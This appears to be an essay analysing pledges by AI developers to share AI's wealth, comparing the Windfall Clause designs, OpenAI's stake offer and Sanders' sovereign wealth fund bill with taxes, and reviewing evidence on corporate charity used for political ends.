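Togo's emergency cash went to people in Togo because their own government was paying. AI developers have made promises to a much larger group. OpenAI set out in 2015 to benefit humanity as a whole, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas for ensuring that advanced AI "benefits everyone".

One of those ideas is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public spending. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it would provide for "every citizen". The Decoder reports that OpenAI's document focuses mostly on the United States, although OpenAI writes that the solutions "must ultimately be global". In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund in Britain, where he is a member of parliament.

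A government has good reason to put its own citizens first, since they elect it and pay its taxes. But AI developers affect people in most of the world. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova warns that if machines become cheaper than the lowest-paid workers, companies may move production back to rich countries, and poorer countries would lose their export jobs. She cites an estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Under that estimate, the Global South outside China would receive only $1.7 trillion, though most of the world's people live there.

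A company's own giving can be even narrower. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) offers $50 million to US charities that are interested in using AI and work mainly in the 50 states or the District of Columbia, which excludes even those working mainly in Puerto Rico. The Foundation has other programs, and its medical research could help people everywhere.

### Reading a pledge with one person in mind

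A good way to check a pledge is to imagine a particular person, such as a translator in Manila who has lost her clients to AI. Does the wording entitle her to anything? If not, who could decide to pay her, and who could replace those people if they chose badly?

Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations". The translator might belong to one of those populations, but she has no way to tell. Anthropic's board directs the fund by default, and she cannot vote for board members.

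The OpenAI Foundation's $50 million goes only to American charities, so she can easily tell that it is not for her. The Foundation's board is responsible for that choice. An attorney general can act if the directors misuse charitable money, but not merely because he would have picked better causes. Many rules allow managers to be removed for stealing but not for being incompetent. A pledge should therefore state who can remove the people in charge and on what grounds.

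### Dividing $488 billion

Who receives the money can matter more than how much is pledged. Suppose a company pays $488 billion this year, the amount a very successful firm would owe in the Windfall Clause example. Each dollar would be a larger share of average income in Ethiopia, where output per person (a rough measure of that income) was about $1,270 in 2023, than in the United States, where it was about $83,000.

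| Who shares the money equally | Payment per person | Compared with average income |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world (8.3 billion people) | $59 | 17 days' income in Ethiopia, or six hours' in the United States |
| US residents (342 million) | $1,427 | Six days' income in the United States |
| People in extreme poverty (about 700 million) | $697 | 200 days' income in Ethiopia |

Relative to what each has, a worldwide payment would do more for an average Ethiopian than a US-only payment would do for an average American. But an American who had just lost her job would reasonably prefer the US-only $1,427 to the worldwide $59. Yelizarova proposes a global dividend that starts with the poorest communities and expands as the money grows, which is close to the last row.

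### Four aims and three designs

O’Keefe and colleagues set four aims for whoever hands out the money from a Windfall Clause:

- Effectiveness means doing as much good as possible with each dollar or, on a narrower reading, repairing the harms that AI causes.
- Accountability means preventing misuse, for example by requiring two people to approve each payment and managers to give written reasons for important decisions.
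- Legitimacy means giving everyone some voice, since the clause is supposed to benefit everyone. People might elect some of the managers or have the right to sue them.
- Firms also have to consent, because nobody can make them sign. A design might publicize their generosity or let them influence the spending.

They then sketch three possible designs and say that a real one might combine them.

| Design | Who gets the money | Who decides | How others could challenge or replace them |
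|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Projects that improve people's lives most cheaply | Experts in fields such as public health and economics | A removal procedure, not yet written, and an outside plaintiff with the right to sue |
| Windfall Trust | Every living person, or every adult, equally | Trustees | Beneficiaries could sue under trust law |
| AI for Good Fund | Teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals | An oversight body, perhaps made up of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives | The body could close a team, and an outside plaintiff might sue the body |

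The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund puts effectiveness first. Its experts would probably send most of the money to the poorest countries, where each dollar does the most good. People elsewhere might object to getting nothing, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. If the fund divided all its money by population, about a sixth would go to rich countries.

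Its safeguards also conflict with one another. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that managers vote anonymously, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten because nobody can check how they voted. But then outsiders can't tell which managers voted for a terrible grant and should be removed.

The Windfall Trust is the easiest design to explain, and its equal shares may strike many people as fair. O'Keefe and colleagues call it a democratic way to distribute the money, but in their sketch people have a claim on the trust and can't vote for its trustees. Nobody would hire a lawyer over $59 a year, so the right to sue would be useful only if many people could join one case.

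They suggest that the trust might attract firms by offering to buy the successful firm or its assets, which would return some of the donated money to investors. The purchase could also put a powerful AI developer under the control of trustees acting for everyone. None of the other designs provides a way to do this, although it would work only if the owners agreed to sell.

The AI for Good Fund gives the most to the firms. Firms could sit on its oversight body because they understand the technology, and they might deduct free use of their AI systems from what they owe. A firm could then help decide how to spend its own donation, and could give part of that donation as products that cost it little to provide. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow such gifts only when a team asks for them. That limit is sensible, but the price the firm puts on its products would also need checking.

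### The Windfall Trust that exists today

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology, describes the Windfall Trust's original aspiration as a fund in which everyone born on Earth would own a share. So far, the Trust has mostly done research and advised on policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode with the Trust's chief executive, calls the Trust a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects.

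Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* is a guide to possible policies for governments that have no plan yet. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a two-day workshop that the organization held with the Trust in Washington in July 2026. There, 46 people from AI developers, unions, civil society and international organizations considered two very different futures and what to do now in either case. The Trust has also helped survey about a thousand people in 62 countries on their priorities for the AI economy. It does not appear to have collected a windfall or paid anyone a dividend.

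Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, thinks the original Windfall Clause probably isn't enough, partly because companies could evade it. She suggests other sources of money, such as a charge on large firms that automate much of their workforce.

OpenAI now provides some of the Trust's money. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists the Trust among 14 grant recipients that will share $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. The Trust will expand its working groups in North America, Europe and Latin America and start an international one. OpenAI writes that decisions about sharing AI's benefits "should not be made by technology companies alone", but it chose the 14 projects from more than 400 responses. The grants are too small to buy much influence, but the Trust would find it harder to criticize OpenAI if it came to depend on them.

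### What happened to promises about viruses and genetic data

Two earlier international agreements asked companies to share what they gained from a common resource. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. Indonesia was supplying the material for vaccines it might not be able to buy in a pandemic.

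WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants potentially pandemic flu viruses from WHO's laboratory network must sign a contract with at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for developing countries at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also owe a combined $28 million a year.

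Companies have paid most of this money, and it has helped poorer countries improve their laboratories and prepare for outbreaks. WHO's director-general decides how to spend it, with advice from an expert group that represents every region, and member governments set the split between preparation and emergencies. The contracts also cover hundreds of millions of vaccine doses, but no flu pandemic has tested these contracts yet. A country could still block exports from factories on its territory, as India did with Covid vaccines in 2021.

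The Cali Fund has done much worse. Researchers can download genetic sequences from free databases and use them to develop drugs, cosmetics and crops. At a 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, members of the UN's biodiversity treaty agreed that large companies that profit from this data should pay into the fund. The suggested rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, and at least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million a year at the profit rate or $10 million at the revenue rate.

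The fund opened in February 2025. Payment is voluntary unless a country makes it compulsory. The first contribution, $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI, arrived about nine months after the fund opened.

Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts two reasons for sharing AI's benefits. One is fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk. The other is a deal, as in the earlier Nagoya Protocol, under which companies share benefits in return for genetic resources. Vaccine makers have to deal with WHO because they will need samples of the next virus. Companies that use genetic sequences already have them, so the Cali Fund has to rely mostly on their sense of fairness.

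People who want a share of AI's profits still have some things to trade, though they are often in the weaker position because developers have already trained models on their writing. Yelizarova points out that AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law, and suggests granting these exemptions in exchange for a living income. Governments can also offer data center sites or access to a large market, but a small, poor country has little that a developer needs.

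### Why one country might share with another

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three motives for sharing AI's benefits internationally. Some people want economic growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to develop and control their own technology, which the study calls technological self-determination. Governments may also share benefits for geopolitical reasons, such as winning allies or rewarding countries that follow safety rules.

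These motives can favor different policies. Cash can support growth directly, while chips, data and training are more useful to a country that wants to build its own systems. A government seeking influence may prefer to subsidize access to its own companies' models. That could help the recipient's economy, but once schools and hospitals depended on the models, the government subsidizing them could threaten to cut off access. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes who gets the benefits of AI.

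Free access can be worth more than a small cash payment. Dennis and colleagues note that a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in early 2025, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. At that price, a free subscription would have been worth $240 a year, about four times the $59 payment. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and many others would rather have the cash.

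Someone must also decide who receives the money within each country. If a foreign company pays people directly, it takes a decision about their country's resources away from their government. If it pays the government, officials may keep the money or reward their supporters. Dennis and colleagues don't settle this, but they want poorer countries to help design any scheme.

They also doubt that rich countries would keep their promises. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's longstanding foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income. Sharing may be unnecessary if AI becomes cheap and spreads by itself, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, think current trends could leave billions of people out.

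### Should donors choose?

Letting the donor decide avoids many of these negotiations. In 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped start Fast Grants, which aimed to answer scientists who wanted money for Covid research within 48 hours. An international board could hardly have agreed on its rules that quickly. An AI developer may also know before any government does which jobs its next model will affect.

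Donors can also keep money away from governments that would misuse it. When the World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad, it required a law that reserved most of the government's oil income for needs such as health and education. After the income began to arrive, Chad changed the law to spend more on security, and in 2008 the Bank gave up on the arrangement. An independent donor could have stopped paying or funded clinics and schools directly.

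But acting quickly can leave out the people a gift is supposed to help. Many parents in Newark, New Jersey, first heard about Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to their public schools when he announced it on Oprah Winfrey's television show in 2010. Consultants received millions, and residents fought over school closures. A later study found that students made faster progress in English but not in math. The gift did some good, but parents who disliked parts of it had no way to remove Zuckerberg.

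Donors may also favor solutions that suit their business. The OpenAI Foundation says charities applying for its $50 million need not use any particular company's AI, which is a useful safeguard. But it expects them to show a real interest in AI, so a legal aid office that only wants to hire another lawyer would have a weak application. A fund that let recipients set their own priorities might well pay for the lawyer.

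Donors can give up this choice without handing the money to a government. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 residents of Austria, selected to reflect its population, decide what to do with €25 million of her inheritance. They met over six weekends, heard from experts and divided the money among 77 organizations. Engelhorn had no veto. An AI developer could give a similar panel control of its fund, but it would first have to decide which countries the members should come from.

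## Comparing a pledge with taxes and public ownership

A government that taxed AI companies would not need a panel like Engelhorn's, because its legislature can already decide who gets the money. Some pledged wealth might have reached the public through taxes anyway.

### Subtracting what the public would have had

A pledge's additionality is the estimated amount the public will receive with the pledge in place, minus what it would probably have received without it.

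Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gives 5% of its equity, worth $50 billion, to an independent public fund. Before the gift, Congress was about to pass a tax that would cost the company $6 billion a year. Some legislators now decide the company has contributed enough and vote for a lower tax or none. The table uses a 5% discount rate to value the lost tax, so $1.05 next year is worth $1 today.

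| Effect of the gift on the tax | Value of the lost tax | What the gift adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 billion |
| $2 billion a year less for ten years | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| $2 billion a year less, permanently | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| No tax at all, permanently | $120 billion | −$70 billion |

In the last row, the public receives $50 billion from the gift but loses $120 billion in tax revenue, which leaves it $70 billion worse off. This assumes that Congress would otherwise have passed the tax, which nobody can be sure of. If the tax had only a 25% chance of passing, the expected loss of revenue is $30 billion, and the public gains $20 billion on average. The gift breaks even if the chance was about 42%.

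A tax deduction can also reduce what a gift adds. The federal tax on corporate profits is 21%, so a company that deducted the whole $50 billion would pay $10.5 billion less in tax. The annual limit on such deductions would spread the saving over many years, and a company without profits could not use the deduction.

Personal pledges raise a different problem. If Anthropic's founders would have given away most of their stock anyway, their pledges made the gift public but didn't increase it.

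Congress does not appear to have passed a tax aimed at AI developers, so nobody can show that a pledge has reduced one. But politicians and companies proposed several larger schemes in 2026, which give some idea of what the public might otherwise receive.

### OpenAI's fund and its offer of shares

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its April policy paper. According to the passage Noema quotes, the fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to fund it. Altman's earlier proposal for an American Equity Fund would have raised the money through a yearly levy.

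The passage doesn't specify who would vote the fund's shares. A fund that spread its money across hundreds of companies would have few votes in any one of them, so it could share the gains from AI without much influence over a developer.

OpenAI describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and no such fund exists. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that OpenAI's paper presents the company as a responsible steward while it faces more competition and prepares to sell shares. That may well be true, but Congress could set up a good fund whatever OpenAI's reasons for suggesting it.

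A more specific offer became public in July. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares to start a public fund. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each US resident. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each resident would get about $6 annually.

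OpenAI wanted other American AI companies to hand over similar stakes. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the shares might go into Trump accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as investment accounts for children.

The reports do not settle who would vote the shares. One possible model is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the company, took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, so the public can profit from a stake that gives it little control over the company.

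OpenAI's motives seem to have been partly political. The *Financial Times* (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to clear political obstacles by giving the Trump administration a financial interest in its success, and to respond to public anger by sharing wealth. The talks became public six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*). But Altman first suggested a stake in early 2025, so the delay cannot have been the original reason.

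An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favor. If it worked, the government might weaken its oversight in return for the public's shares. For example, an official might let OpenAI release a risky model a month early because the government owned part of the company. The added risk would belong in the test of additionality, although it would be very hard to put in dollars.

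In July the talks were still "very preliminary", according to Axios, and a deal would probably require an act of Congress. The government had acquired its Intel shares under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for a public stake in the AI companies. OpenAI and the government do not appear to have announced an agreement by early December.

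### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a much larger, compulsory scheme on June 18, 2026. Under his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then own half the company's stock. Whenever the company issued more shares, for instance to pay employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

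The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with very large amounts of computing. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Because the threshold depends on receipts, the tax would apply even to companies that make no profit, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) notes. Anthropic would therefore owe half its stock under the bill but nothing under the Windfall Clause's sample schedule.

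Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and place directors on each company's board. The president would choose them from lists that the leaders of Congress submit, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own stock in the companies. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They would have to publish their votes every quarter, so citizens could see what the commissioners had done and blame the politicians who chose them.

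With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass one alone. The bill also takes a proportional amount of each class of stock and overrides company charters. At Anthropic, the Treasury would presumably receive a second Class F share and split the founders' 50.1% of the vote with them.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that 5% of the fund each year could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,023 per resident. But the bill lets Congress spend up to that 5%, after costs, on either direct payments or needs such as health care and housing, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

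The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, paying people must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the obvious source is dividends. Other shareholders would own half of each company, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends. That total is about 2.6 times NVIDIA's latest yearly profit of $269 billion, and Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends. The commission might choose to sell some shares, but it would lose the votes that come with them.

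Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

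Even a bill with little chance of passing can matter to the test of additionality. If the pledges of 2026 made the Sanders bill one percentage point less likely to become law, the expected loss to the American public would be 1% of $7 trillion, or $70 billion, which is the value of the stock in Anthropic's fund at the offer price. The real loss would be smaller if the tax drove share prices down, and also because part of the stock would come from Americans who own it through their pensions.

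There is no clear evidence that the pledges had this effect, and they may have had the opposite one. The Sanders bill's findings cite proposals by OpenAI and Anthropic for public funds as proof that industry leaders support the idea. A company's offer of 5% also makes it harder to argue that the public deserves nothing.

### Objections to government stakes

The American Action Forum, a center-right research group, objects that government directors would serve political goals. The bill requires them to promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and environmental sustainability, even when this hurts a company's finances, and it protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The group's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that other directors might go along with them for fear of retaliation. A company could also use its government directors to press for rules that keep out new competitors.

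Sanders would probably reply that the bill is meant to make directors put public safety ahead of profit. That is a fair reply on safety, but "worker welfare" could justify almost any decision, including keeping a wasteful factory open in a politically important state, and shareholders would be unable to challenge it in court.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies, because the companies might stop competing. The bill would put representatives with the same instructions on the boards of all the leading developers. It forbids the commission to coordinate how the developers compete, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban. The ban might also hinder safety. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a commission that asked every developer to delay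 its next model might violate the ban.

Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would treat some companies that relocate as American for tax purposes, but it could not stop a founder from starting a new company in London or Singapore. Companies would probably also sue, arguing that the tax takes their property without compensation.

Any government stake, including the 5% that OpenAI discussed, gives the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently. The government already has some reason to do so because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake therefore adds fairly little to that incentive, while a 50% stake would add a great deal. But a stake may affect officials more than a tax of the same size, since its price can drop within minutes of a decision to delay a model.

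An ordinary tax would avoid most of these problems. Axios quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responding to the talk of stakes with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Congress could tax AI companies' profits at a higher rate, or tax tokens, the small pieces of text that developers count to measure and charge for the use of their models. A profits tax would raise nothing from a developer that made a loss. A token tax would raise money immediately, though customers would pay some of it through higher prices. Either tax could leave decisions about dangerous models to safety law, which seems better suited to them than shareholder votes.

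O'Keefe and colleagues point out that national taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, and tend to do less good per dollar than the best charities. A translator in Manila would get nothing from the Sanders fund, but might get something from a pledge to the whole world. This is an advantage of pledges, provided the donor chooses excellent charities and pays them.

### What the giver gains

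O'Keefe and colleagues expect a firm that signs a Windfall Clause to gain goodwill, hire more easily, and face less risk that a government will regulate it heavily or seize its property. Lighter regulation benefits the firm but harms the public if the rules would have been good.

Generosity does not reliably protect a company from seizure. Union Minière, a Belgian company, supplied much of the uranium for the first atomic bombs from its mine in the Congo. It built housing, hospitals and schools for its African workers, and it controlled much of their lives. The Congolese government took over its mines at the start of 1967. The company had also made enemies a few years earlier by supporting the breakaway province of Katanga, and its services for workers were unlikely to win those enemies back.

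Giving may do more to make individual officials lenient. Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich studied American prosecutions of companies for bribing foreign officials in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2015). Companies with better ratings for social responsibility received lower fines, and differences in the bribes or in the companies' cooperation did not seem to explain this. The sample was small, but even a modest effect is troubling because prosecutors are supposed to ignore a defendant's charity.

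### Charity that follows politics

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, looked for political motives in grants from charitable foundations funded by large American companies. In 2010, for example, while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman on the House committee that handles financial services.

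Because a single gift is not enough evidence, researchers looked for a pattern across foundations' tax returns. For each company and member of Congress, they counted how many of the issues the company lobbied on came before the member's committees. Committee assignments and lobbying priorities change, so they could compare the same foundation's gifts to the same district at different times. When a member became more important to a company's business, its foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. These gifts fell for a time after a member left Congress, then recovered.

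They also found that a nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a grant from a corporate foundation as one without, after accounting for state, size and field.

To estimate how much corporate charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues compared it with donations from companies' political action committees (PACs), which give to election campaigns. A 10% rise in their count of shared issues was associated with about 6.4% more PAC money and 0.4% more charity. If all PAC money is political, the ratio of these increases suggests that about 6.3% of the charity is political too. Companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what PACs gave candidates in the 2013–14 election cycle.

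The 6.3% estimate assumes that a committee seat makes charity and PAC money more useful by the same proportion. If the seat helps PAC money twice as much as charity, the estimate doubles. On either estimate, most corporate charity had no political purpose that this method could detect. Because the study measures only what companies gave, it cannot show what they got in return.

These findings show a gap in Anthropic's promise not to use its fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The promise would still allow a grant to a food bank in an important senator's state, because such a grant is legally neither. An independent board that chose the recipients would close this gap better than a ban on lobbying.

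Companies can also gain from what their grantees write. American agencies usually invite public comments on a proposed regulation before finalizing it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from corporate foundations. Shortly after a company gave a nonprofit money, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

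Bertrand and colleagues report that when charities a company had recently funded also commented on a proposed rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments. An official who doesn't know that the company funds the charity may think the two reached the same view independently.

Companies may partly be funding groups that already agree with them and can now afford to speak up. The official would still want to know about the money. Agencies could ask commenters to disclose grants from companies the regulation affects, which would cost very little. This matters for AI because developers now fund groups, including the Windfall Trust, that study how governments should respond to AI.

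### Does sharing make people accept powerful companies?

Politicians seem to think that sharing AI's wealth would increase public support for it. President Trump predicted in June that Americans would like AI better if they could benefit from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The best evidence comes from outside AI, and it is mixed.

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site in their community. About 51% said they would. When interviewers added that the government would pay residents thousands of dollars a year, support fell to 25%. Raising the offer changed few minds. Many people had apparently seen accepting the site as a civic duty and were less willing to do it as a paid service.

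Ownership may work better than payment. In 2011 Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik compared two towns in eastern Germany with nearby wind farms. Residents were more positive in the town whose community owned part of its wind farm than in the one where a commercial company owned the whole wind farm. But the study covered only two towns, which may have differed in other ways.

Regular dividends have a disappointing record of winning public support. Canada returned most of its carbon tax revenue to households, and Switzerland returns part of its carbon tax revenue. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues reported in 2022 that people in both countries greatly underestimated what they received. Telling them the correct amount raised support for the tax only modestly in Switzerland and may have lowered it in Canada. The Canadian government ended the consumer tax and the payments in 2025. People may not give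 an AI company much credit for a dividend they barely notice.

Giving can still improve people's opinion of a company in ways that have nothing to do with the gift. In experiments that Alexander Chernev and Sean Blair published in 2015, people who tasted a wine liked it more after learning that the winery gave to charity. The effect shrank when people thought a company was acting out of self-interest. If the same is true of AI, a pledge could make people think a developer's models are safer than they are, at least until people suspect the developer's motives.

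Polls show how much opinion a dividend would have to change. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The survey did not test whether a payment would change their answers. A pollster could test this by describing a yearly AI dividend to a random half of respondents, then asking all of them about the companies and the rules. If those told about the dividend liked the companies more but wanted rules just as much, legislators would have less reason to worry that pledges buy acceptance. The experiment would still measure only whether people accept a company's power, not whether that power is rightful.

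### The case for taking the money

A self-interested gift can do as much good as a selfless one. Bertrand and colleagues cite a charity for farmworkers' housing in Washington State, which one of the state's senators had helped establish, as an example of a charity for which a politician can claim credit. Several large banks' foundations gave to it, and a decent house is just as useful to a family whatever the banks' reasons for helping to pay for it.

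Donors' motives affect where the money goes. If companies favor politically useful charities, a better charity in a district that doesn't matter to them may get nothing unless someone else chooses the recipients.

An official can also accept a company's gift without giving anything in return. Congress could accept a 5% stake in OpenAI, put the shares in a fund that safety regulators don't help run, and tax the company as planned. If OpenAI withdrew the offer on those terms, Congress would learn that the company had expected something in exchange.

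In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced insurance against sickness, accidents and old age, partly to draw workers away from the Social Democrats, whose organizations he had banned. It was perhaps the most successful self-interested gift in history. Workers had a legal right to the benefits, and Germany still has all three kinds of insurance. But the Social Democrats won the most votes in the election of February 1890, and Bismarck lost office the next month.
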